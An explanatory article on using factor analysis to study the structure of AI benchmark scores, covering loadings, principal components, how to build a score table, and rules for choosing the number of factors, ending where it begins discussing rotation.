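# Factor structure of AI capability measures and forecasting of abilities that emerge together

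## What factor analysis of AI test scores asks

Factor analysis is a statistical method for explaining why many measurements rise and fall together. From scores on a set of tests, a researcher estimates a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that could account for the pattern. Psychologists devised the method in the early twentieth century to study human mental abilities. Since 2023, researchers have also applied it to large language models, AI systems that learn from very large collections of text and can answer questions, write and program. They want to know whether the many things these systems do depend on a few underlying abilities, and whether knowing this would help forecast what later systems will do.

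A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, used to compare AI models. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the rest, even though the benchmarks appear to cover unrelated skills. This pattern shows up in almost any product launch. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, for example, the accompanying table put it ahead of all earlier models on nineteen benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, treats such tables as a statistical oddity.

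Researchers arrange these results in a score table, with one row for each AI model and one column for each benchmark. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) has 421 rows and 12 benchmarks, which range from graduate-level science questions to simulated banking work. Some of Zhu's rows are the same underlying model with a different reasoning setting.

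Standardising a benchmark's scores means subtracting their average from each score and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. A standardised score of +1 is therefore one standard deviation better than the average AI model in the table. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of the models' standardised scores on them. It is 1 when the two sets of standardised scores are identical, near 0 when they have no linear relation, and negative when models that do better on one benchmark tend to do worse on the other. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' ranks on each benchmark, which suits benchmarks whose scores bunch up near zero or full marks.

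A table in which every pair of benchmarks correlates positively has what psychologists call a positive manifold. Zhu found one in the 96 rows that had no missing scores, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as another mathematics test does. Krakauer's smallest correlation, between a test of writing short programs and a hard general-knowledge test, was only 0.04.

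### The one-factor model

The simplest account of a positive manifold is that a single unobserved quantity drives all the scores. In the one-factor model, an AI model's standardised score x on a benchmark is

x = λf + u

Here f is the AI model's level on the factor, which is the same for every benchmark. The loading λ is how strongly this benchmark's score depends on the factor. The unique part u covers whatever affects the score on this benchmark only, such as a skill no other benchmark tests, an odd answer format, or error. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) gives the general version, x = Lf + e, where f is a list of several factors and L is a table of loadings.

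The factor, like the scores, has an average of 0 and a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. We also assume that the unique parts are uncorrelated with the factor and with one another. If we multiply the equations for two benchmarks and average over all AI models, every term that contains a unique part averages to zero, leaving only λ₁λ₂. The correlation between two benchmarks is therefore the product of their loadings.

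Suppose a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9, a coding benchmark 0.8 and a history quiz 0.7. Mathematics and coding should then correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, mathematics and history at 0.63, and coding and history at 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the common variance, the share of a benchmark's variance that comes from the factor. This is 0.81 for mathematics and 0.49 for history. The rest is the unique variance, which makes up about half of the variance in AI models' scores on the history quiz.

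Researchers can observe only the correlations, so they calculate the loadings from them. In the example, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, the loading for mathematics. Real loadings are often higher than those in the example. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) fitted one factor to the scores of 156 AI models on 10 benchmarks. Every loading exceeded 0.76, and the factor explained 75% of the total variance.

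With three benchmarks, this exercise can't test the model, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations. A fourth benchmark makes the model testable. If the fourth is a second coding test with a loading of 0.6, the model predicts a correlation of 0.48 between the two coding tests. If the observed correlation is 0.68 and the other five match the model's predictions, no set of four loadings can reproduce all six, and the two coding tests must share something that the mathematics and history tests lack.

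A group factor, meaning one that some of the benchmarks share, would supply the missing 0.20 if the loadings on it were 0.4 and 0.5 (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20). In a bifactor model, all four benchmarks load on the general factor, and the coding factor covers only what the general factor leaves unexplained. Such a factor is usually called a specific factor, though older texts use "specific" for an ability that belongs to one test alone. In a second-order model, the group factor represents the whole coding ability, and the general factor explains why group factors correlate.

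The example also shows that a test's unique variance depends on which other tests are in the table. The first coding test had a unique variance of 0.36 when it was the only coding test. Adding the second turns 0.16 of that into common variance, although the first test itself has not changed.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were the first to apply factor analysis to language models. Across 29 models and 27 tasks, where the average correlation was 0.56, they found three group factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). School mathematics problems loaded at 0.96 on reasoning, and summarising news articles loaded at 0.91 on comprehension. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three factors are better treated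 as illustrative than established, because 29 models are few for 27 tasks and the fit was poor by the usual standards.

### Factors and principal components

Many studies of AI scores use principal components instead of factors, and the two are easy to confuse. A principal component is a sum of the benchmark scores, weighted to capture as much of the total variance as possible. The second component does the same for the variance the first leaves over. Each component has an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it accounts for. Because each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to twelve, and a component with an eigenvalue of 1 accounts for as much variance as one benchmark.

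In the mathematics, coding and history example, the eigenvalues are 2.28, 0.45 and 0.27, so the first component accounts for 2.28 ÷ 3, or 76% of the variance. The factor that generated these correlations accounts for 0.81 + 0.64 + 0.49 = 1.94 of the 3 units of variance, or 65%. The component's share is larger because it also includes some of the unique variance of each test.

| Benchmark | Loading on the factor | Common variance | Unique variance | Correlation with first component |
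|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| History | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The last column overstates how well the weaker benchmarks measure the shared ability. History appears to measure it nearly as well as coding does, because the component is computed partly from the history score, including its noise. Kearns points out that principal components amount to a factor model with the error term set to zero. Principal components and factor analysis give similar results for a large table with high correlations, because the parts unique to each benchmark partly cancel when many scores are summed, but the results can differ for a small table.

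Studies of AI scores usually report these figures first. Zhu's first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of 12, or 79% of the total variance, and the second was 0.91. Krakauer's first eigenvalue, from 19 AI models on five benchmarks, was 4.50 out of 5, or 90%, and Krakauer's "G-factor" is a principal component. Epoch AI used a wider and patchier collection of benchmarks and found that the first component held about half the variance. The "Claudiness" in its title is a small second component on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. Such percentages are comparable only between similar sets of benchmarks, and only if they use the same base. Common variance is smaller than total variance, so using it as the base makes the leading factor look larger.

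### From schoolchildren to language models

Factor analysis began with a class of 22 pupils at an English preparatory school. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the psychologist Charles Spearman tabulated the correlations between their results in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical pitch and music. The correlations were all positive, from 0.40 to 0.83, and Spearman concluded that all these activities drew to different degrees on one "common fundamental Function". He also noticed an exception among closely related subjects, in that two Latin exercises shared something that two French exercises did not. Three decades later, in *The Vectors of Mind*, the American psychologist Thurstone (1934) allowed for such exceptions by including any number of common factors in the theory. He also warned that the dominant factor changes with the choice of tests. In 1993 John Carroll reanalysed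 460 datasets and arranged human abilities on three levels, with a general factor at the top, eight broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the base. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, estimates that the general factor accounts for 30% to 70% of the differences between people's scores on any test. The middle level remains in dispute. *Revisiting Carroll's Survey of Factor-Analytic Studies*, a later reanalysis, concluded that Carroll had probably extracted too many broad abilities, and that almost all of them added little to the general factor.

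Unlike schoolchildren, the language models in a score table have an order in time, because companies build each one to beat its predecessors. Early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, as Krakauer notes, and that alone raises the correlations between tests. Epoch AI points to a benchmark in its data that spans GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models so far apart will rank the same way on almost any test. Rankings of models released within a single year can vary more from test to test.

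Many AI models are also derived from other models. According to Kearns, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac began a study published in 2024 with 3,862 entries from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. Statistical tests treat each row as an independent draw, but a lightly modified copy of another model is not independent, so a table of hundreds of rows can hold far less information than its size suggests. Developers also train on overlapping collections of internet text, work towards the popular benchmarks, and may release only the models that score well in internal tests. Unlike a pupil, an AI model has a size, known at least to its developer, that strongly affects nearly all its scores. A general factor in such data might reflect one real ability, or it might reflect size, release date or spending on every skill at once.

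### Abilities that appear together

Forecasters care about when an ability arrives as well as how it correlates with others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ability as emergent when performance stays at chance level up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. Kearns cites modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), where accuracy suddenly began to climb once training passed about 10²² arithmetic operations. Two or more abilities co-emerge when they pass their thresholds at nearly the same scale, point in training or calendar date.

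Researchers choose the thresholds, and how sudden a jump looks depends partly on how they measure performance. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that smoother measures of the same performance improve gradually. But jumps do occur within training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports abilities that appeared abruptly, at training steps that varied with the random numbers used to start training. Larger models acquired them earlier and more often. Two abilities could therefore appear together in one training run and far apart in the next.

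Highly correlated abilities can still emerge at different times. Suppose two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on the factor f, so their scores correlate at 0.81, and an ability counts as having emerged when the score passes some practical threshold. The threshold is 0.9 standard deviations below the average on the easier benchmark and 0.9 above it on the harder one. Ignoring the unique parts of the scores, an AI model passes the first threshold when f reaches −1 and the second when f reaches +1. Moving from one of these crossing points to the other may take years of development. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because standardising the scores removes the difference in difficulty. Forecasting whether abilities will emerge together therefore requires the loadings, the crossing points and a rough estimate of how fast f is rising.

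*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes attempts to predict a late-arriving ability from simpler tasks that correlate with it. Whether factor analysis can make such predictions more broadly depends on three questions. Can AI scores be described by fewer factors than there are benchmarks, and if so, how many are needed? Does the same structure appear in small and large models, in later generations and in repeated training runs? Does knowing that structure help forecast scores, or the order in which abilities arrive, better than a model's size and release date already do?

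## Building the table of models and benchmark scores

Errors in the score table can show up as factors in the analysis. Building the table takes a lot of judgement, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) shows. For this paper, a research group at Microsoft collected published scores to build BenchPress, a program that estimates scores nobody has measured. They started with the release posts and technical reports of a few recent models, added every competitor those documents mentioned, and filled gaps from public leaderboards. By May 2026 they had 188 models and 316 benchmarks, but scores for only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs. After merging duplicates and dropping models and benchmarks with few scores, they kept 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, which fill 23.3% of the table.

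### Which models count as separate cases

The near-copies described earlier include fine-tunes (models trained further on extra data), merges (models that combine the weights of several others) and quantised models (which store their weights less precisely). Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Many entries came from a small number of base models, which skews the estimated factor structure towards the largest model families.

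A formula from survey statistics can be used to estimate how much information is lost when a table includes many versions of the same base model. If a table has n rows in families of m models, and scores within a family correlate at ρ, an average over the table is only as precise as one over n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent rows. For example, if a table has 20 versions of each of 30 base models and ρ is 0.9, its 600 rows are worth about 33 independent ones. Correlations computed from the table lose precision in much the same way.

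The argument for keeping fine-tuned copies is that they do differ, and some methods need thousands of rows. *metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) removed merged models and entries the leaderboard had flagged, leaving 6,875 models from 1,355 users, but still compared the remaining problem to testing "several batches of clones". As a check, it kept only each user's newest model and found that the distribution of scores hardly changed. But different users often fine-tune the same base model, and correlations can change even when the distribution doesn't, so this check gives little evidence about how the copies affect the factors.

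Duplicate rows for a closed model usually come from its reasoning settings, which control how much intermediate reasoning the model does before it answers. Some tables, including Zhu's, give each setting its own row. This suits a study of what extra reasoning does, but one row per model is safer for a study of how abilities vary between models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep the setting that the developer features.

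An analyst can detect an inflated sample by leaving out one model family at a time and repeating the factor analysis. If removing the Llama descendants shifts the loadings a lot, the factor partly reflects that family. Resampling whole families instead of single rows gives more realistic error margins.

### Which benchmarks to include

A coverage rule sets the minimum number of scores a model or benchmark needs to stay in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required 15 benchmarks per model and 8 models per benchmark, and applied the rule repeatedly because dropping a benchmark can push a model below its minimum. Requiring 16 models per benchmark would have produced a table with 47.6% of its cells filled, but with only 53 models and 53 benchmarks. Stricter rules also favour popular models and benchmarks.

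Epoch AI requires each pair of benchmarks to have at least five models in common, which is too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.73 from five models has a 95% interval of about −0.43 to 0.98, compared with 0.57 to 0.84 from fifty models.

Two versions of one test can create a factor by themselves. Suppose each version has a loading of 0.8 on the general factor, which predicts a correlation of 0.64 between them. If the observed correlation is 0.95 because they share a format and question style, the remaining 0.31 produces another factor on which both versions load at about 0.56. An analyst might name it "competition mathematics", but only those two columns load on it, and it vanishes when either is dropped. Averaging the versions into a single column keeps the extra precision and avoids the spurious factor.

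Even a careful table can include overlapping columns. Zeng and Papailiopoulos aimed for one column per test family, yet their list includes MATH and its 500-question version, three years of the AIME mathematics contest, and the Aider Polyglot coding test in two answer formats. It also includes a few composite indices, which correlate with their component scores because they are calculated from them.

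The mix of benchmarks also limits which factors can appear. *BenchMIRT* (Allen Institute for AI, 2026) analyzed 100 open-weight models on six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks and found two main dimensions, reasoning and safety. The institute acknowledges that a different selection could have produced different dimensions. One safety test, WMDP, correlated at −0.89 with reasoning because it gives credit for lacking dangerous knowledge. An analyst who overlooks the scoring direction could mistake such a column for a break in the positive manifold.

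### Missing scores

The simplest way to handle missing scores is to keep only complete cases, meaning models with a score on every chosen benchmark. This avoids filling in scores with estimates, but it leaves few models. In the BenchPress table, the largest complete blocks contain 42 models for four benchmarks, 11 for seven, and 6 for thirteen.

Computing each correlation from whichever models have both scores keeps more data. However, each correlation then describes a different group of models, and the full set may be one that no single group could produce. If A and B correlate at 0.9, and B and C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more in any single group, but a table built from pairs could show 0.2 for A and C. The contradiction appears in factor software as a negative eigenvalue, which would mean a negative amount of variance.

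Imputation fills the gaps with estimates. Using each benchmark's average as the estimate weakens correlations. If a third of each column is missing at random, a true correlation of 0.8 falls to about 0.53. Matrix completion does better by fitting a few factors to the observed scores and using them to predict the missing ones. But inferring the number of factors from the completed table is circular, since a table completed with two factors will appear to have two. In the completed BenchPress table, all 133 benchmarks load on the first component with the same sign, compared with 131 when Zeng and Papailiopoulos used only the reported scores. A sounder way to estimate loadings is maximum likelihood on the incomplete table, which uses each row's available scores without filling in the gaps.

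That method still assumes that the observed scores account for why others are missing. Often they don't. Developers choose what to publish, evaluators stop running an easy test once new models approach full marks, and few people run a very hard test on old, weak models. An old test and a new one may therefore share only a narrow band of similar models, which lowers their correlation. For a straight-line relationship with constant scatter, the correlation r becomes

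r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread of scores on the first test in the narrower group, divided by the spread in the full group. With r = 0.8 and half the spread, r′ is 0.55. To look for this, an analyst can compare models that have a score on a benchmark with models that lack one, using other benchmarks that both groups took. A large difference in their averages means the gaps carry information.

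Collecting more data will not necessarily fill the gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated their table in August 2026 under the same coverage rule and got 129 models and 253 benchmarks. Only 15.0% of the cells had scores, because the number of benchmarks had grown faster than the number of results.

### Floors, ceilings and guessing

Percentages bunch up near the ends of the scale. A model that improves from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of its errors, while one that improves from 90% to 95% removes half. The logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, reflects this:

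logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Raising a score from 50% to 55% increases its logit by 0.20, from 0 to 0.20. Raising it from 90% to 95% increases the logit by 0.75, from 2.197 to 2.944, which is almost four times as much.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. Let c be the score from pure guessing, such as 0.25 with four options, and q the share of questions a model can truly answer. If it guesses at random on the rest, its score is p = c + (1 − c)q. Solving for q and taking the logit gives

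ln((p − c) / (1 − p))

On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a step of 0.44 in log-odds without the correction for guessing and 1.25 with it. From 90% to 95%, the steps are 0.75 and 0.77, so the correction matters mostly for weak models. It assumes blind guessing, so it overstates the knowledge of a model that can rule out two of the four options.

Neither formula makes scores at the extremes reliable. On *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), an 899-question test with a 10% chance level, the weakest of 42 models scored only modestly above chance. Scores of 11% and 13% on this test would differ by 1.1 corrected logits, although luck typically moves each score by a percentage point. A score below chance has no corrected logit.

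The same happens at the top of the scale. The BenchPress data include two official scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the 30-question AIME 2025, 100% from the release post and 99% from the model card. The logit of 100% is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a question to the counts of both right and wrong answers, but even then the gap between 29 and 30 correct is 1.13 logits. It is better to leave out a benchmark where most models score near 0% or 100%.

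The usual problem with keeping raw percentages in the table is a factor that groups benchmarks by difficulty instead of content, with easy tests on one side and hard ones on the other. Rank correlations work despite curved relationships between scores, but they can't separate tied models. Ratings and dollar amounts don't have a fixed upper limit like percentages do, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos leave them untransformed.

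### Mixed prompts, harnesses and reported scores

A harness is the software that gives a model questions and marks its answers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning a model can change its score by 1 to 3 points, and that switching harness can change it by more than 5. Standardising removes any shift that is equal for all models, so the problem is shifts that favour some kinds of model.

*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) tested eleven models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with five. The seven base models gained between 2.1 and 4.1 points from the examples, while the four models tuned for chat or instructions gained between 0.4 and 2.1. As a result, the base version of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, was a point behind its chat version without examples and a point and a half ahead with them. If some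 columns of the table use examples and others don't, this difference between base and chat models can be mistaken for an ability.

Scores from developers add a second bias, since companies can choose the prompts and settings that show their models at their best. Raising all of a developer's scores exaggerates the general factor, while raising scores on a few favoured tests produces a group factor specific to that company. When sources disagreed, Zeng and Papailiopoulos preferred the developer's release post to an independent leaderboard, which suits the aim of predicting publicly reported scores. For factor analysis, the independent score is preferable where coverage allows. They also describe the table's sources inconsistently. They write in one passage that about half the scores come from outside the model's own developer, and in another that four in five come from the developer's materials.

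The test setting affects scores even after a model's release. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface, whereas most people use them in a chat window, and scores from the first do not reliably carry over to the second (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026). To detect any of these problems, an analyst can check whether a factor sorts models by developer or harness, and can compare scores where two sources cover the same cell. The August BenchPress release makes that comparison easier by keeping 2,756 alternative scores beside the main ones.

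### The main sources compared

The best-known sources differ most in who runs the tests. In HELM, a Stanford University project, one team runs every model under common conditions. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used its results for 66 models on MMLU and 72 newer ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten answer options. The Open LLM Leaderboard also used a common test harness, but the public chose the models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports 3,792 models in the leaderboard's first version and 1,543 in its second on 30 November 2024. Other counts are larger because researchers copied the data on different dates and filtered it differently.

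| Source | Size | Coverage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 66 and 72 models in the two sets above | Many tasks, common conditions, answers to single questions | Few models |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 1 | 3,792 models, 6 benchmarks | Mostly complete | Near-copies, open models only, tests that are now easy |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 1,543 models in 2024, later over 4,000; 6 benchmarks | Mostly complete, harder tests | Near-copies, open models only |
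| Artificial Analysis | Live listing, no fixed size | Recent open and closed models, tested by one company | Separate rows for reasoning settings; the benchmark set changes |
| Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub | 15 benchmarks in its correlation study | Models from 2019 onwards | Sparse, with wide gaps in release date |
| BenchPress, May 2026 | 84 models, 133 benchmarks | 23.3% of cells | Mixed conditions, many scores from developers |

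No source in the table combines many unrelated models, many benchmarks and uniform testing. A leaderboard with thousands of fine-tunes and six tests can provide a lot of information about those tests but little about abilities they don't cover. The BenchPress table has the opposite problem, since it covers more abilities but provides less information about each.

### Epoch AI's correlations and the effect of time

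The median rank correlations quoted earlier, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, come from the Benchmarking Hub. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. Its published analysis gives the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17, and one passage swaps the two correlations. The shorter newsletter version gives 15 benchmarks and reports the higher correlation within categories.

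Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years correlate more strongly, and the formula for restricted spread can be used to estimate the size of this effect. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.5 among models from a single year. If adding older models doubles the spread of scores on the first test while the underlying relationship stays the same, the correlation rises to 0.76. A wider spread also shrinks the differences between categories. If the spread tripled, correlations of 0.6 within a category and 0.4 across categories would become 0.91 and 0.80, cutting the gap from 0.20 to 0.12. The small gap Epoch AI found between correlations within and across categories is therefore weak evidence that coding and mathematics draw on the same ability.

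Epoch AI also compared each benchmark with its Capabilities Index, a single score meant to summarise overall ability. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. High correlations are unsurprising because the index uses those benchmarks as inputs.

### Scores on single questions

Item-level data record whether each model answered each question correctly, which reveals faults that an average hides. For example, if strong models miss a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Jiang and colleagues argue that without such records, nobody can tell whether a rising average reflects better models or leaked questions.

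The *metabench* study shows what else they offer. Kipnis and colleagues started with 28,632 questions from the six benchmarks of the first Open LLM Leaderboard and more than 152 million answers. They discarded questions that nearly every model got right or that had almost no relation to the total score, then drew 350 from each benchmark. To these they applied item response theory, a family of models from educational testing. In its basic form, the probability of a correct answer is

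P = σ(aθ − d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong from weak models, and σ is the logistic function, the inverse of the logit. A longer version adds a guessing level for each question, which replaces the single chance rate c used above.

A question is most informative about models that have an even chance of getting it right. Its information is a²P(1 − P), which falls towards zero when the question is far too easy or too hard for the model. Kipnis and colleagues divided the ability scale into bands and kept the most informative question in each. With the resulting 858 questions, under 3% of the original number, they could reconstruct the full benchmark scores with a typical error of 1.24 percentage points and the overall average with an error of 0.58 points.

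They then factor-analysed the six estimated abilities, one per benchmark, and a single factor accounted for 79.3% of the total variance. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, to 0.97 for WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. But six benchmarks are too few to identify much more than one factor, because they yield only 15 correlations. A model with three unrestricted factors also has 15 free parameters, so it can't be tested.

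*From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed a table of 5,055 models by 858 questions, the same size as metabench's, without first reducing each benchmark to one number. It found three factors, one dominated by GSM8K, one by commonsense tests including WinoGrande, and one by TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. Both tables still contain the near-copies, and each factor follows particular benchmarks so closely that it may partly reflect question format. Still, the two analyses cover what appear to be the same models and give different results depending on whether the columns are benchmarks or questions.

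Item-level data can also show that a benchmark measures something other than what its label suggests. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning in Ai2's analysis and at −0.06 with safety. Many of its questions require a model to keep track of who did what. A table of benchmark totals labelled by category would have put BBQ in the wrong group. However, most developers publish only totals, so item-level data is often missing for the newest closed models.

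### A checklist before fitting factors

- Keep one row per base model, or resample whole families when estimating error.
- Keep one column per test family, remove composite indices, and make higher scores mean better performance throughout.
- Report how many models each pair of benchmarks shares, and check whether models with missing scores differ from the others.
- Use guess-corrected logits for multiple-choice tests, ordinary logits for other percentages, and drop benchmarks where most models are near a floor or ceiling.
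- Record who ran each test and how, then repeat the analysis on scores from a single evaluator.
- Store each model's release date and, where known, its size, so that later analyses can account for them.

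## Deciding how many factors the scores support

An analyst has to choose the number of factors before estimating the loadings. An extra factor always improves the fit to the observed correlations, because its loadings can match chance patterns as well as real ones. Researchers therefore rely on stopping rules, but different rules applied to the same score table can yield counts as far apart as one and five.

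### Eigenvalues above one and the scree plot

The simplest rule, named after the psychologist Henry Kaiser, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, meaning it explains more variance than a single benchmark does (*Stochastic Approximation EM for Exploratory Item Factor Analysis*, 2019).

Kaiser's threshold of 1 is too low for a small table, because unrelated benchmarks still correlate by chance and those correlations inflate the leading eigenvalues. One of Krakauer's tables has six benchmarks but only nine models, and its second eigenvalue is 1.49, so Kaiser's rule would count a second factor. But in random data of the same shape, the second eigenvalue exceeds 1.92 one time in twenty, so 1.49 is within the range expected by chance.

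Kaiser's rule can also miss a real factor. Suppose a table has two mathematics tests and two coding tests, with correlations of 0.80 within each pair and 0.48 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 2.76, 0.84, 0.20 and 0.20. Kaiser's rule keeps one factor, although the two kinds of test differ.

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues in descending order. The analyst looks for the bend where the line levels off and keeps the factors before it. In the four-test example, the line levels off after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two factors, but the steepest drop comes after the first, so another reader might keep only one. Burnell and colleagues read their own plot as showing three or four factors. In *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024), which applies factor analysis to measurements of computer code, the plot could be read as showing anywhere from two to seven factors.

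### Parallel analysis, worked through

Parallel analysis, which John Horn introduced in 1965, replaces the fixed bar of one with a bar that depends on the size of the table. Zhu's data show how it works. They come from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, with 548 model configurations. Zhu kept benchmarks with at least 60 scores and configurations with at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that qualified, then set aside one test of image understanding. That left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. Three of the twelve, which simulate paid work or multi-step computer tasks, had scores for only 112 to 121 configurations, so just 96 rows are complete. Parallel analysis of those 96 rows takes four steps:

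1. Calculate the eigenvalues of the real correlations and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of 96 rows and 12 columns with independent random numbers and calculate its eigenvalues. Repeat this many times.
3. For each position in the order, find the value that only 5% of the random tables exceed. Horn originally used the average.
4. Starting with the largest, keep factors until a real eigenvalue falls below the random one.

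| Position | Zhu's eigenvalue | Random-data line | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.53 | 1.79 | Keep |
| Second | 0.91 | 1.57 | Stop |

The random lines are above one because unrelated benchmarks can correlate by chance across 96 models. In random-matrix theory, the largest random eigenvalue is approximately (1 + √(p/n))² for p benchmarks and n models. With p = 12 and n = 96, that is 1.83, close to the simulated 1.79. With 30 models, it would be 2.66.

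*Deterministic parallel analysis* (2017) describes a 1986 comparison of five rules for choosing the number of factors, using simulated data where the true number was known. Parallel analysis was consistently accurate, and about 65% of its errors were overestimates. It does less well on right-or-wrong answers to single questions, according to a simulation reviewed in *A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020), so it may be less accurate on the item-level tables described earlier.

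### How a strong first factor hides a second

Tables of AI scores pose a particular problem for parallel analysis because their first factor is so large. The first component of Zhu's table takes 9.53 of the 12 units of variance, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven. The second component would need 64% of that remainder to reach 1.57, the threshold set by random tables. Random tables have no dominant factor, so much more variance is left for their second component.

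A fairer comparison is with data that contain exactly one factor. If all twelve benchmarks loaded equally on a single factor, the second eigenvalue in a table like Zhu's would be about 0.4. The real value, 0.91, is more than double that, which might reflect a modest second factor or just one benchmark that has little in common with the rest. So the test rules out a large second factor but is weak evidence against a small one.

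*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, measured the strength of twelve language models in fifty games and used this comparison to decide how many factors to keep. After accepting a first factor, it simulated tables with only one factor and counted how often a second factor as large as the observed one appeared by chance. This happened in 19% of the simulations, so the study kept one factor. The comparison data method, another variant, adds factors to the simulated data as long as they bring it closer to the real data.

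Parallel analysis can be based on principal components or on common variance alone. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applied both versions to eight safety benchmarks. The component version kept two factors, and the common-variance version kept three. The study concluded only that there were at least two abilities.

The common-variance version of parallel analysis tends to overcount factors in large tables. As rows are added, the thresholds it sets from random data fall towards zero, so even a trivial overlap between two tests can count as a factor. In *Teaching Software Metrology*, parallel analysis of a very large data set suggested 21 factors, compared with five under Kaiser's rule and six in theory.

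### Information criteria and held-out prediction

Other rules judge the fitted model instead of the eigenvalues. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 ln L + m ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the model, m is the number of free parameters and n is the number of rows. The model with the lowest BIC wins. With twelve benchmarks, one factor needs 24 parameters (twelve loadings and twelve unique variances) and two factors need 35. Over 96 rows, each extra parameter costs ln 96 = 4.56, so a second factor must lower −2 ln L by about 50 to be worth including.

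For Zhu's table, BIC is lowest at four factors, while Kaiser's rule, the scree plot and parallel analysis all give one. BIC differs because it responds to small patterns that are statistically clear. Suppose two benchmarks each have a unique variance of 0.2 after one factor, and those leftovers have a covariance of 0.1. The leftovers then correlate at 0.5, which is easy to detect with 96 rows, but the component that captures them has an eigenvalue of only about 0.3. The four-factor result calls for some caution because Zhu's released notebook doesn't include the calculation behind it.

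Held-out prediction is a more practical test. The analyst hides some scores, fits models with different numbers of factors to the rest, and picks the number whose model best predicts the hidden scores. A factor that fits only noise should make those predictions worse.

Zhu hid each of four work-related benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. Compared with predicting from the models' average score on those eleven, using two factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.021, where the hidden benchmark has a variance of 1. Three factors reduced it by 0.037, four by 0.058 and five by 0.059. The gain had nearly levelled off by four, in line with BIC. Some of it may come from closely related benchmarks, since the table includes two versions of Terminal-Bench and two of τ-Bench. But prediction also improved for GDPval, a test of professional work with no closely related benchmark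 in the table. These results are for ridge regression, a linear method. Zhu's two tree-based methods did worse with three factors than with the average.

The best number of factors for prediction also varies between data sets. Zeng and Papailiopoulos use two in BenchPress. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first component explained almost 70% of the variance, and parallel analysis kept up to three components. Two factors predicted better than three in some of its tests, and more than three did better in others. The study still used three for its main results, because choosing the number that best predicted the hidden scores would have made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

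### Rotation and the share of the first factor

Choosing the number of factors does not determine the loadings. With two factors, each benchmark can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two loadings. Turning the axes changes the coordinates, but the model still predicts the same correlations. Analysts therefore choose the axes that make the factors easiest to interpret, a step called rotation.

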